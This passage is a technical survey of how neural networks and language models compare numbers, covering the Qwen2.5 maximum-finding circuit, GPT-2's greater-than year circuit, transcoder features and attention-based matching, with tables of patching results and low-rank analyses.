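- F(4) + G(3) ≤ 0.

Adding the top two lines gives F(3) + F(4) + G(3) + G(4) > 0. Adding the bottom two gives the same sum, which must be zero or less. This contradiction arises for any two distinct values under any code. For example, if a readout returns 1 for both equal pairs, its results for the two unequal pairs add up to 2, so at least one unequal pair scores 1 or more. A readout that is positive only for unequal pairs runs into the same contradiction.

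A linear readout cannot detect equality from place codes either, despite the view that number-selective responses suit same-or-different judgements. But place codes can make equality easy to detect with a nonlinear step. If both numbers use the same ten one-hot units, the sum has one unit at 2 when the numbers are equal and two units at 1 when they differ. Ten neurons, one per unit, can then detect a match by computing ReLU(p_c − 1), where p_c is the summed activity of unit c. A magnitude code needs only two neurons, however many values there are. The two-neuron test for a fixed value, w − |n − c|, becomes ½ − |a − b|, which is positive only when the integers a and b are equal. Those two neurons can also work from a place code if their input weights convert it to a magnitude.

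Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, construct a solution with four ReLU neurons and no constants. For single numbers it amounts to

|a + b| − ρ|a − b|.

When the two numbers are equal, only the first term remains, and it is positive. When they differ, ρ has to be large enough to outweigh that term. On the digits 1 to 9 the hardest pair is 8 and 9, which gives 17 − ρ, so ρ has to be above 17. Tong and Pehlevan use random vectors, and the network then rejects an unequal pair with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, or about 94% at ρ = 10. In their experiments, networks whose hidden weights changed a lot during training found this kind of solution from few examples and applied it to symbols they had never seen. Networks whose hidden weights barely changed needed many more training symbols, up to a number proportional to the square of the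 input dimension.

Attention scores escape the proof because they multiply the two vectors instead of adding them.

### How Qwen2.5 picks the larger number

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) traced a comparison of this additive kind through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 28 layers. The prompt gives one worked example, the maximum of 12 and 4, and then asks for the maximum of two two-digit numbers. The model answers correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of distinct two-digit numbers.

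Their main tool is activation patching. In one example, the clean prompt contains 99 and 61, and a second prompt contains 12 and 61. They copy part of the activations from the clean run into the second run. If that part controls the comparison, the model should treat 12, the first number in the second prompt, as the larger one. It does, and it answers 12 rather than 99, which means that the patched activations determine which position the model picks, and the model fetches the number from that position afterwards.

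The circuit has four stages:

1. At the end of layer 13, the first number's activations trace a number curve, which is visible in plots of the first and third principal components. One direction, u, carries the part that matters for the comparison. The position along u rises with the number, and Hindupur and colleagues summarise the trend with a logarithmic fit.
2. Head 14 of layer 14 attends from the second number back to the first, whatever the first number is, and writes it along a new direction, v₁. The second number already lies along its own direction, v₂. The cosine similarity between v₁ and v₂ is −0.08, so they are almost at right angles.
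3. The residual stream adds the two, giving v₁f₁(a) + v₂f₂(b). Every pair of numbers is now a point in a plane, and a straight line in the plane separates the pairs whose first number is larger from the rest.
4. Neurons in the MLPs of layers 14 and 15 turn the position in the plane into a single two-valued signal for which number is larger.

Qwen's comparison works even though the numbers are stored along a curve. It uses only one direction per number, whereas Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the curve itself to determine where to break a line.

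The next table gives the share of 400 test pairs in which the patch made the model choose the smaller number. Answers are scored by their first digit. Where scoring the whole number changes the share by more than one percentage point, that second share is in brackets.

| Patched part | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector at the first number, layer 13 | 7.2% (0.3%) | – |
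| Direction u at the first number, layer 13 | 94.0% | – |
| Full vector at the second number, layer 13 | 0.0% | 98.0% (11.5%) |
| v₂ at the second number, layer 13 | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| v₁ in the output of head 14, layer 14 | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| v₁ in the stream before the layer 14 MLP | 71.0% | – |
| v₁ and v₂ patched separately | 67.5% | 88.5% |
| The plane of v₁ and v₂ before the layer 14 MLP | 81.0% | 94.8% |
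| Full vector at the second number, layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% (11.5%) |
| One direction after the layer 15 MLP | 100.0% | 65.5% |

The rows for the second number's position show that the first number arrives there in layer 14. At the end of layer 13, patching the entire vector has no effect if only the first number has changed. In layer 14, after the copying head has written its output but before the MLP, patching the plane alone achieves 81.0%, almost as much as patching the full vector at the end of the layer. In a separate test, Hindupur and colleagues set the two coordinates in the plane to values typical of chosen numbers, on a nine-by-nine grid, and the model's answers changed as the decision boundary predicts. Earlier work on how GPT-2 completes ranges of years had struggled to establish such a causal link between number geometry and behaviour.

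Full-vector patches at the second number mostly produce a garbled answer, because they also transfer digits. For example, when 33 replaces 70 next to 55, the patched model answers 30, which combines the tens digit of 33 with the units digit of 70. Patches along single directions rarely garble the answer this way.

The top row of the table is harder to reconcile with the account. The full vector at the first number's position includes the component along u, so patching the full vector makes the same change as patching u, plus changes in all other directions. Yet the full patch succeeds 7.2% of the time, while patching u alone succeeds 94.0% of the time. The other components must be counteracting u or disrupting the answer in some other way. Patching u is a very effective way to control the answer, but its effect in isolation overstates how the model's own activations at that position affect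 the answer when the number changes.

Hindupur and colleagues' method for finding u may contribute to this. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction by gradient descent until swapping the activations' component along it changes the answer as intended. They list as a limitation that this method can find shortcuts that control the output without being part of the model's normal computation. With only 16 training examples, the search reached 100% on those examples but 68.8% on new ones, so they used 128. A second search from a different starting point found nearly the same direction for two-digit numbers (cosine similarity 0.99) but a less similar one for three-digit numbers (0.82).

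At the second number's position, the search found a direction that partly encoded the outcome of the comparison instead of the number. v₂ therefore comes from principal component analysis, which does not use the answer. This problem cannot affect u, because the model has not yet processed the second number at u's position.

### Why neurons compare within local regions

A line separates the two answers in the plane, so a single linear readout could make the decision, but the neurons in layer 14 work on separate regions. Some, such as neuron 9459, compare the two numbers only within a limited range. Others, such as neuron 6150, mark a range of values or respond when the two numbers are close together. Neurons in layer 15 combine these outputs and, over the whole range, respond positively when the second number is larger and negatively otherwise.

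To find these neurons, Hindupur and colleagues estimated how much each of the 37,888 neurons in the two MLPs contributes to the plane's effect. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, ranked in the top 20 both when the first number changed and when the second did. Holding these twelve at their unpatched values significantly reduced the effect of patching the plane.

Hindupur and colleagues attribute the local regions to the gating in the model's SwiGLU units. In an invented example, a unit multiplies two readouts, b − a and a gate of a + b − 150. For the pair 80 and 90, the gate is 20 and the product is 200. For 90 and 80, the product is −200. For 20 and 30, the gate is −100, which the activation function reduces to almost zero, so the neuron's output is also almost zero. The neuron therefore compares a and b only when both are large. A neuron that responds when the numbers are close together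 also depends on this multiplication, because no linear readout of the sum can single out pairs with a = b.

The gating explains how local comparisons arise but not why they are useful. They may provide a cleaner signal. If both projections are logarithmic, the linear readout is log(a/b), which is 2.29 for 99 against 10 but only 0.010 for 99 against 98. The part of the model that fetches the selected number needs an equally clear signal in both cases, and the direction after layer 15 is close to two-valued. Turning log(a/b) directly into a step would require a pair of neurons with a slope of about 100.

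Local neurons could also use a different gain in each region, with more amplification for large numbers because logarithmic steps shrink as numbers grow. They could correct misalignments between the two projections too. Hindupur and colleagues found a straight boundary, which is compatible with such misalignments because the numbers in each pair they sampled have different first digits and are at least 10 apart. The model handles close pairs correctly, but the patching experiments did not cover them.

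Results from probes are consistent with this. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* compared pairs of numbers in different notations by estimating each magnitude with a linear regression and checking which estimate was larger. This method was less accurate when the numbers were within a factor of two of each other, and no better than chance when they were within about 15%. Classifiers trained to predict which number is larger exceeded 95% accuracy in the higher layers. They were also less accurate on close pairs, but the drop was much smaller in four of the seven open models. In those four, the network has probably already compared the numbers more precisely than the regressions can. However, the regressions minimise average error over a wide range of numbers, so their noise is weak evidence of the precision available to the model's own neurons.

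Neurons that respond to a region of pairs resemble a place code for pairs. A full code of this kind would need 8,100 units to cover all pairs of two-digit numbers and, like Cheng and Lippl's lookup table, would not generalise to new pairs. Qwen's local neurons are much coarser. A neuron such as 9459 still compares two graded magnitudes within its region, so it can handle pairs in that region that never occurred in training.

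### Three numbers

With three numbers, Qwen seems to compute at each number whether that number is the largest so far. At the second number, the circuit runs as before and writes a flag along one direction in layer 15. At the third number, heads 14 and 18 of layer 14 bring in the first two numbers, and the stream holds v₁f₁(a) + v₂f₂(b) + v₃f₃(c). Local neurons in layer 14 and later neurons in layer 15 then produce a flag for whether the third number is the largest.

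No single linear readout could produce this flag if the numbers lie on a logarithmic scale. When c = 50, the readout must be positive for a = b = 40, but not for a = 80 and b = 20 or for a = 20 and b = 80, because 50 isn't the largest in those cases. But log 40 is exactly halfway between log 20 and log 80, so the readout for a = b = 40 is the average of the other two and can't be positive. The same contradiction arises on a linear scale, with 60 in place of 80. A linear readout would work on a scale that grows fast enough, such as powers of three, where 3^c − 3^a − 3^b is positive exactly when c is larger than both a and b. Since Qwen's scale is compressed, the nonlinear neurons are necessary here.

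At the last token before the answer, a head in layer 20 attends to the position of the largest number. Two principal components of the stream at that point have the same effect on the model's output as the whole vector. Hindupur and colleagues don't know how the model gets from the flags to this position. They suggest that it may pick the *last* number with a positive flag. The first number counts as the largest so far by default, so the flags for 40, 70 and 20 are yes, yes and no, and the last yes belongs to 70. This rule always finds the maximum, because no number after the maximum exceeds it.

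The evidence for the three-number circuit is weaker than for the two-number one. Patches rarely changed the answer, so Hindupur and colleagues measured shifts in the logits instead. Patching the second number's direction at the third position had little effect even on the logits, and they conclude that the model detects a winning second number through a different mechanism.

They also caution that patching shows a direction in either circuit is sufficient to change the answer, but not that the model needs it, because other routes through the network may do the same job when it is removed. The study covers one model and one operation, choosing a maximum. For three-digit numbers at least 100 apart, they repeated only the analysis of the number representations.

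### Comparing facts about people and places

Many comparisons require the model to recall numbers that aren't in the prompt, such as the two birth years needed to answer whether Einstein was born before Newton. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) studied such questions about birth years, death years and latitudes, mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They took 5,000 entities for the three attributes from Wikidata, removed those whose values the model didn't know, and built 5,000 yes-or-no questions from pairs of the rest. With the best of ten wordings, the model correctly answered 75.6% of the questions about births, 74.8% of those about deaths and 56.0% of those about latitudes.

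They then looked for the numbers in the activations at the last token of each name. Partial least squares, a form of regression that first reduces the activations to a few directions, predicted the values from five directions with R² above 0.8 for all three attributes. To test whether the model uses these directions, they added a multiple of the strongest one to the second name's activations and counted how often the answer changed. For births and deaths, adding this direction changed far more answers than adding a random one. For latitudes the difference was small, which is unsurprising because the model could barely answer those questions.

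The count includes every change of answer, but a magnitude code also predicts which way each answer should change. When the question is whether the first person was born earlier, and if the direction carries the birth year, moving the second person's year later should change answers only from "No" to "Yes", never from "Yes" to "No". El-Shangiti and colleagues don't report these two kinds of change separately, and they note that they did not explore how the results depend on the size of the added vector.

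The layers where this effect occurs agree well with the circuit for explicit numbers. Changing the second name's activations affected answers only in roughly the first half of the layers. When El-Shangiti and colleagues repeated the birth-year experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Hindupur and colleagues studied, the effect disappeared at around layer 16. In the two-number task, the comparison is complete after layer 15, so changing a number in later layers should no longer affect the answer. The match is only suggestive, because Qwen got just 4% to 58% of the birth-year comparisons right, depending on the wording.

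### Quantities with units

Units test whether a model adds first and applies the threshold afterwards. To compare 110 cm with 1.2 m, a model could put numerals and units on a logarithmic scale and compute

log(110) + log(0.01) − log(1.2) − log(1) ≈ −0.04,

using base-10 logarithms. The result is negative, so 1.2 m is longer. This is again a sum of separate terms, so one linear readout is enough in principle, provided that the terms are precise.

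*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda et al., 2026) reports that seven Qwen and Olmo models don't behave like this near the boundary. Their accuracy was high when the margin was large but dropped sharply as it approached zero. In regressions predicting how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base prefers one metric length over another, the exact margin explained 69% of the variance over all examples but only 2% for margins within 0.2 of zero. Features that record only which numeral is larger and which unit is larger explained 82% overall and 76% near zero. Intervening on the subspaces for these numeral and unit differences also shifted the models' answers.

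A readout of this kind applies thresholds too early. Whether the model compares 110 cm or 130 cm with 1.2 m, the numeral favours the first quantity and the unit favours the second, but only 130 cm is longer than 1.2 m. Once the model has reduced each difference to its sign, both comparisons have the same signs, so any later sum gives the same result for both.

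## Favouring every answer above a given number: the GPT-2 year circuit

After a prompt that ends "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any two-digit number from 33 to 99 is a valid next token. The model therefore has to raise the logits of these 67 candidates together and keep the other 33 low. The task across all start years can be described as a table with a row for each start year, a column for each candidate, and high values wherever the candidate is later than the start year.

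The additive readout that compares two given numbers doesn't work here. If the logit of candidate y after start year n were F(n) + G(y), F(n) would shift every candidate's logit equally. The softmax would cancel it, and the model would predict the same years whatever the start year. The start year therefore has to change different candidates' logits by different amounts.

A linear readout of a magnitude code can favour later years if each candidate year y has its own weight on the start year n, as in the earlier example with closing brackets. With logits of (n + 10)y/25 − y²/50, the probabilities form a bell curve centred on n + 10 with a standard deviation of 5. For start years well below 99, this puts about 97% of the probability on later years, using no neurons. But the probability doesn't rise sharply after n, and the first valid year is only 1.5 times as likely as the start year.

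### GPT-2's predictions have a sharp edge

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced this computation in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. Their prompts follow the template "The <noun> lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", with 120 nouns such as "siege" and "voyage". They ran 10,000 prompts with start years drawn from 768 years between 1000 and 1899. They left out years such as 1700 because GPT-2's tokenizer keeps them as single tokens, so "17" followed by "00" doesn't occur in normal tokenized text.

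Probability difference is the total probability GPT-2 gives to years after the start year minus the total it gives to the start year and all earlier ones. It averages 81.7%. Cutoff sharpness, which averages 6.0%, is the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. GPT-2's probabilities jump right after the start year, stay high for 15 to 20 years and then drop, perhaps because wars and voyages rarely last longer.

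It is easy to score high on probability difference. A model that answers 99 to every prompt scores 100%, and the bell-shaped example scores about 94%, more than GPT-2 does. Cutoff sharpness guards against this, and the bell-shaped example scores only 0.9% on it. GPT-2's 6.0% is higher than it looks, because a model with a perfectly sharp cutoff scores 5.3% if it spreads its probability evenly over all valid years, and 7.7% if it spreads it over the next 20.

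Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B also solve the task. In each model, the top prediction is valid for 99.6% of prompts, according to *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026). The paper also lists the heads in each model that attend most selectively from the last token to the start year. A head's attention pattern doesn't show that the head contributes to the answer, so these lists alone don't show whether the three models use GPT-2's circuit.

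### From the start year to the last MLPs

Hanna and colleagues found the circuit with path patching, which is activation patching restricted to a chosen route through the network. They ran each prompt a second time with the start year changed to 01, and let the result through on selected connections only, such as the one from MLP 10 to the logits. If MLP 10 normally raises the years after 32, it now raises the years after 01, and the probability difference falls. The circuit they found has four stages:

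1. Heads in layers 5 to 9 attend from the last token to the start year and copy it. Multiplying a head's output by the unembedding matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits, gives a spike at the start year. The start year outranks every other token in the vocabulary.
2. MLP 8 works mainly through the MLPs after it. Patching its direct path to the logits lowers performance by 14%, while patching its paths through later MLPs lowers it by 39%.
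3. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the years after the start year. In a heatmap with start years down the side and candidates along the top, their outputs form an upper triangle. MLP 10 acts mostly on the logits directly (56% against 16%), and MLP 9 acts about equally in both ways (28% and 32%).
4. MLP 11 raises roughly the first 50 years after the start year.

The heads' spike by itself would make the model repeat the start year, which is wrong. The MLPs have to outweigh the spike and move the prediction to later years.

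To test the circuit as a whole, Hanna and colleagues gave the real start year only to the circuit's paths and 01 to everything else. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they reported as 89.5% recovery, and cutoff sharpness rose to 8%. When they swapped the inputs, the probability difference fell to −36.6%. The circuit is therefore nearly sufficient for the task, and the rest of the model can't do it without the circuit.

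Two later studies support parts of this wiring. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) kept all of GPT-2's MLPs but only the original study's attention heads, and obtained 76.8%. Restoring the missing MLPs closes a little under half of the gap between the circuit and the full model. The other heads presumably account for the rest.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, traced contributions backwards through ordinary runs of GPT-2, without changing any activations. Layer 0 contributes heavily to everything, so they also ranked the components without it. In that ranking, head 1 of layer 9, which Hanna and colleagues had identified as an input to MLP 9, had a median rank of 3.5 out of 55. For MLP 8, the best of the six heads in the original circuit ranked 2nd out of 60, but another ranked only 31st. The MLP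 8 result is weaker support than it appears, because the best of six heads picked at random would rank about 7th.

### What one neuron can contribute

MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons, and patching most of them has almost no effect. Each neuron has one fixed set of output weights, so it raises some candidate years and lowers others in a fixed pattern, and its activation only scales that pattern. Its contribution to the table is an outer product,

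contribution(n, y) = h(n)·v(y),

where h(n) is the neuron's activation after start year n and v(y) is its effect on the logit of candidate y when its activation is 1. Every row of the contribution has the same shape. The rows of a greater-than table have their edges in different places, so no single neuron can produce the table.

The important neurons in MLP 10 differ from one another. The fourth most important raises the logits of later years whatever the start year. The third contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 and has a distinct pattern for the others. The tenth lowers the logits of all candidate years together when the start year is in roughly the last decade of the century, where few valid answers remain. Lowering them all equally doesn't change which year is most likely, but it moves probability to tokens that aren't years.

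Hanna and colleagues added up the contributions of the top ten neurons and got a rough greater-than table. Using the top 100 or 200 neurons gave a sharper table, with a consistent rise between each start year and the next year.

### A blurred table is cheap and a sharp edge is expensive

The singular value decomposition writes any table as a sum of outer products, ordered so that the first K give the best possible approximation with K products. The greater-than table for the values 0 to 99 has a 1 wherever y > n and a 0 elsewhere, which makes 4,950 ones. Its components have the squared sizes

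sₖ² = 1 / (4 sin²((2k − 1)π/398)), for k = 1, 2, …, 99,

and these add up to 4,950. The first component has 81.1% of the total, the second 9.0% and the third 3.2%. In the first, v rises with the candidate year like the first quarter of a sine wave, and h falls with the start year like the first quarter of a cosine. This component favours late years, most strongly after early start years.

The equality table has a 1 only where y = n. Its 100 components are all the same size, and each accounts for 1% of the total, so there are no large ones to start with.

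| Outer products kept | Share of the greater-than table | Share of the equality table | Average rise at the greater-than cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 98.0% | 10% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.7% | 50% | 51% |
| 99 | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The last column gives the rise from the start year to the next year, as a share of the full step from 0 to 1. Fifty products reproduce 99.7% of the greater-than table, but the rise is still only half of the full step.

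The last two columns are nearly the same because the edge of a greater-than table is an equality table. Subtracting column y of the greater-than table from column y + 1 leaves a single 1, in the row where the start year is y. Suppose K units, with any activation profiles, have output weights that fit the greater-than table as closely as possible in squared error. The fit projects each of these column differences onto a space of at most K dimensions. The diagonal entries of such a projection add up to at most K, so the fitted rise at the edge averages at most K/99 over the 99 start years.

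The limit holds for any unit that scales a fixed output vector, not only for neurons. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which includes greater-than among its test tasks, splits weight matrices into units that each read from a few input dimensions and write to a few output dimensions. Each of these units, like a neuron, contributes one outer product.

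Adding the same amount to every candidate's score doesn't change the softmax output, so each row's mean can be subtracted. This changes the figures somewhat. The first three components of the greater-than table then hold 60.8%, 15.2% and 6.8%, while the equality table has 99 equal components, so the contrast between the two tables remains.

If a network has only a few components, using larger logits to compensate for a blurred edge concentrates the probability on a few of the valid years. With three components, making the next year ten times as likely as the start year requires a full step of about 76 logits. A 5% ripple among the valid years is then 3.8 logits, which makes some of them 45 times as likely as others.

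This interpretation of GPT-2 fits the sums of neurons well. Summing ten neurons gives a blurred triangle, and summing a hundred or more gives a visible edge. It is only an interpretation, because Hanna and colleagues did not decompose their heatmaps. Real neurons also overlap, so ten of them reproduce the triangle less accurately than the ten best components would. The computation is also spread across several MLPs.

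GPT-2's preference for the next 15 to 20 years increases the number of components needed. A table with ones only for the 20 years after each start year has 1,790 ones. None of its rows or columns sums to more than 20, so no component can have a squared size above 400, or 22% of the total. Reaching 93% of the total therefore takes at least five components, compared with three for plain greater-than.

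### Which code do the MLPs read?

The spike that the heads write looks like a place code, with a separate output direction for each year. Hanna and colleagues also found an order in the activations. When they plotted the first two principal components of the input to MLP 8, the start years were arranged clockwise by value. The outputs of the heads that copy the year have the same order, but those of an irrelevant head do not. Much of the order is already in the token embeddings, although 02 to 09 form a separate cluster there.

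A clean place code would make the MLPs unnecessary. The logit of candidate y would be the sum of the units for all earlier start years. Because this sum is linear, an attention head could write the table of logits directly into the residual stream. A head in GPT-2 small passes on 64 dimensions, which is enough to produce about 65% of the full step in the logits on average.

If the year representations instead lie along a smooth curve in a few dimensions, a linear readout can combine only those dimensions and a constant. With six dimensions, the average rise is at most 7%. Neurons can transform these dimensions nonlinearly into many new activation profiles, which sharpen the edge. This would explain why GPT-2 does this computation in its MLPs, but Hanna and colleagues' experiments don't test that explanation.

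Their attempts to show that the model uses the ordered geometry failed. Removing the dimensions found by principal component analysis hardly changed performance. They also applied LEACE, which erases whatever a linear readout could use to predict a given label, to the heads' outputs. The probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. A model that always spread its answers evenly over 51 to 70, as if every start year were 50, would score about 21%, so a lot of information about the start year must have survived the erasure or reached the model's output another way.

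The LEACE result bears on the code differently depending on how the years are labelled. If the label is the year as a single number, erasing one direction is enough to remove all linear information about it. This would destroy a pure magnitude code, but a place code for 97 start years varies in 96 directions and would lose only one, so the neurons could still respond differently to different years. If each year is a separate label, erasure removes far more, and the result is evidence against both codes at the heads' outputs.

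The principal component test has a similar weakness. Two dimensions show the order of the years in a plot, but a smooth place code also has shorter waves in further dimensions, and the MLPs may be able to work from those alone. The failed tests therefore count against the idea that GPT-2 relies on one or two ordered directions, as Qwen does when it compares two given numbers, but they don't show that the geometry as a whole is irrelevant.

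### Prompts that call for an earlier year

The circuit also works on prompts outside the original template. It recovers 98.8% of GPT-2's performance on "The <noun> started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% on a similar prompt about price ranges. It recovers only 67.8% on rising lists such as "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17", but adding MLP 7 and two more heads raises this to 90.3%.

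The circuit also operates on prompts where it gives the wrong answer. After "The <noun> ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the answer should be an earlier year, but GPT-2 predicts later ones. It also wrongly predicts larger numbers for years BC, where a later date has a smaller number. Path patching identified the same circuit in both cases. For "17YY is smaller than 17", where a larger number would be right, GPT-2 uses other heads and MLPs and repeats YY.

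GPT-2's difficulty with prompts that call for an earlier year can't come from how it represents the start year. Apart from the diagonal, the less-than table is 1 minus the greater-than table, so the same activation profiles would work with the output weights reversed. But those weights are fixed, so GPT-2 would need other neurons for less-than and a signal from the context to switch between the two sets.

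Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and general arithmetic. The MLPs could be a lookup table that stores which years follow each start year, and the context would trigger it, sometimes when it doesn't apply. The spectrum of the greater-than table makes a mechanism between the two plausible, because a few broad profiles would capture the general trend for all start years, including rare ones, while the exact cutoff would require something close to a separate entry for each year.

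### Features that respond to ranges of years

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) studied MLP 10 with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to reproduce the MLP's output with few features active at a time. They ran 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and examined the features whose activations varied most. The top three respond to certain ranges of start years and raise the model's scores for the years that follow. As in the original study, information about the start year reaches them through head 1 of layer 9.

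Dunefsky and colleagues then kept only the top k transcoder features, setting the rest to zero, and did the same with neurons. When k was below 24, the features did better than the same number of neurons, and a few features recovered most of the model's performance. The full transcoder did not match the original MLP.

Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, which raises all year tokens about equally. They suggest this flat profile might explain the drop. But an equal boost to all years cannot directly reduce a positive probability difference, since it leaves the ratios between years unchanged and only takes probability from other tokens. The drop more likely comes indirectly, through MLP 11 or through the final normalisation, which shrinks all other contributions when one component adds a large vector.

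These features resemble a coarse place code for the start year, but the training method may have produced their ranges. Ten features that each covered one decade of start years, with the best output weights for that decade, would together reproduce 96.7% of the greater-than table. The ten best components, which are waves over the whole century, reproduce 98.0%. Only one of the ten features would be active at a time, while nearly all the waves are active at once. A training method that rewards sparse activity would therefore tend to find ranges even if the MLP itself uses broad profiles.

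*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a related reason for caution. Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a small number of active features, give each feature a single direction. The paper estimates that a temporal feature in GPT-2 has about ten dimensions. When it approximated the feature with the best single direction out of N, the largest error fell only slowly as N grew. A dictionary of single directions would have to split such a feature into many pieces, even if the model does not.

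Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* found more mixed results with a different dictionary, cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. One influential feature in layer 8 raises candidates above 12, especially those above 60, with no clear dependence on the start year. For example, it promotes 62 even when the start year is 90. Another feature contributes only for start years between 6 and 14, raising candidates from 10 to about 30 and lowering those above.

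Together, one kind of feature would give a general push towards late years and the local kind would add the edge. Goodfire hypothesises that there are many features like the local one. But it selected all its features for their influence on a single prompt, with the start year 1711, and their edges near 12 and activity around 11 partly reflect that choice. The transcoder is also an imperfect substitute for the MLPs, with a token accuracy of 59%.

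GPT-2's neurons have a mixture of broad and local profiles. In MLP 10, the third and tenth most important neurons are selective for ranges of start years, and the fourth is not. This evidence comes from the neurons themselves, so it doesn't depend on any dictionary.

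## Attention scores: finding the equal value versus finding the largest

The attention heads in GPT-2's year circuit copy the start year regardless of its value. A head can also choose among positions by the numbers they hold. For a question about item 12 in a numbered list, it could attend to the key that encodes 12. For a question about the highest bid in an auction, it could attend to the key that encodes the largest number. A magnitude code is enough to find the largest number, but finding a number equal to a given one requires a code with at least two dimensions.

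### Keys on a straight line

Let q be the quantity at the position that is looking, and k the quantity at a position it could look at. If both positions hold a magnitude and a constant, the query side is (q, 1) and the key side is (k, 1). The QK matrix then has four entries, and the score is

aqk + bq + ck + d.

The terms bq and d are the same for every key, so the softmax cancels them. This leaves (aq + c)k, which is linear in k for a given query. The head attends most to the largest key if aq + c is positive and to the smallest if it is negative. With a = 1 and c = −5, for example, a query of 8 selects the largest key and a query of 2 selects the smallest. If the keys are 3, 5 and 9, no query makes the head attend most to 5, because the score for 5 always lies between the other two (or all three tie). A logarithmic scale doesn't help, since log 5 is also between log 3 and log 9.

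An attention sink lets the head compare keys with the query. The sink's score doesn't have to contain the term bq, so bq no longer cancels. Suppose ordinary keys score a(k − q) and the sink scores a/2. Keys above q then score higher than the sink, and all other keys score lower. This is the same softmax switch that detects a fixed threshold, and it is equally sharp at a = 9.2, but the query now sets the threshold.

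Larger keys still get more attention than smaller ones. If q is 5 and the keys are 6 and 9, nearly all the attention goes to 9. The head therefore copies the largest key if it exceeds the query. Otherwise, the head writes almost nothing, provided the sink's value is close to zero. It can't pick the smallest key above the query or average all the keys above the query equally. A theoretical construction in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation* (2021) uses a similar default for exact matching. When no key matches, attention goes to a null position and the head writes zeros.

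### A transformer trained to find the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head, 32 dimensions, and no MLP or layer normalisation, and the models differ only in their random seed. Their average accuracy is 99.92% over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

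The answer comes from the last of the four positions. For each pair of query and key numbers, Gross and colleagues computed the part of the attention score that doesn't depend on position. They decomposed the resulting 64-by-64 table into outer products using singular value decomposition, as for the greater-than table. The largest component has a size of about 7,800, and the next about 13. The largest component is nearly constant on the query side and rises steadily with the number on the key side.

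The score is therefore almost independent of the query (a ≈ 0 in the formula above), and it rises by 1.24 on average when the key increases by 1 (c ≈ 1.24). The order of the numbers also hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the position-dependent part of the scores, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

A step of 1.24 gives each number only about 3.4 times the attention of the number just below it. If the inputs are 40, 39, 39 and 39, the 40 gets 53% of the attention. But attending fully to a number puts its logit about 22 above the average of the others. If that lead also holds between neighbours, the 53% to 47% split puts 40 about 1.5 logits ahead of 39. The direct path from the last token to the output has entries of about 2.5 in size, so it could overturn that lead.

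The nearly rank-one table shows that the scores use a magnitude, but not how the model stores numbers for the copying step, which has to reproduce 64 numbers using 32 dimensions. Gross and colleagues found no comparably short description of that step.

They then used their account of the model to prove lower bounds on its accuracy. The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. The shorter proofs check fewer cases and assume the worst about the rest.

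| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all inputs | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Check pairs of numbers, with worst-case values for the rest | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a low-rank approximation of the score table | 67.5% | 4 million |

The three-number proof relies on the softmax output being a weighted average. If the model is right on every input made up of the largest number, the last number and one other, it is also right when several other numbers are mixed together. The proofs in the last two rows also rely on smaller keys receiving exponentially less attention.

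Every proof computes its bound from the actual weights, so a wrong account of the model would weaken the guarantee but not invalidate it. In one family of proofs, models whose score table was closer to rank one tended to get better guarantees, although this explained only 41% of the variation. The gap between the guaranteed 67.5% and the true accuracy comes largely from small leftover terms, which the proofs have to combine in the worst possible way. The magnitude account is accurate enough to guarantee about two thirds of the answers, but only for tiny models whose inputs are all equally likely.

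### Matching takes a curve

The attention score is a linear function of the key vector, so the highest-scoring key is the one furthest in the query's direction. If the keys lie on a straight line, only the two end keys can be furthest, so no query can select a value between them. For every value to be selectable, each key must be a corner of the convex hull of all the keys, as it is when the keys lie on a curve that always bends the same way.

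The simplest example adds a squared term to the key. With (2q, −1) on the query side and (k, k²) on the key side, the score is

2qk − k² = q² − (q − k)².

With query vector (2q, −1) and key vector (k, k²), the attention score is 2qk − k². For whole numbers, the score is highest at k = q, where it is 1 higher than at the neighbouring keys. This score is twice the logit formula that picks the right number of closing brackets. The query vectors form a straight line, so only the keys have to lie on a curve.

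The second coordinate can be a logarithm instead of a square. If a model stores k on both a linear and a logarithmic scale, the score q log k − k also peaks at k = q, but the peak is only about 1/(2q) higher than the neighbouring scores, or 0.005 at q = 100.

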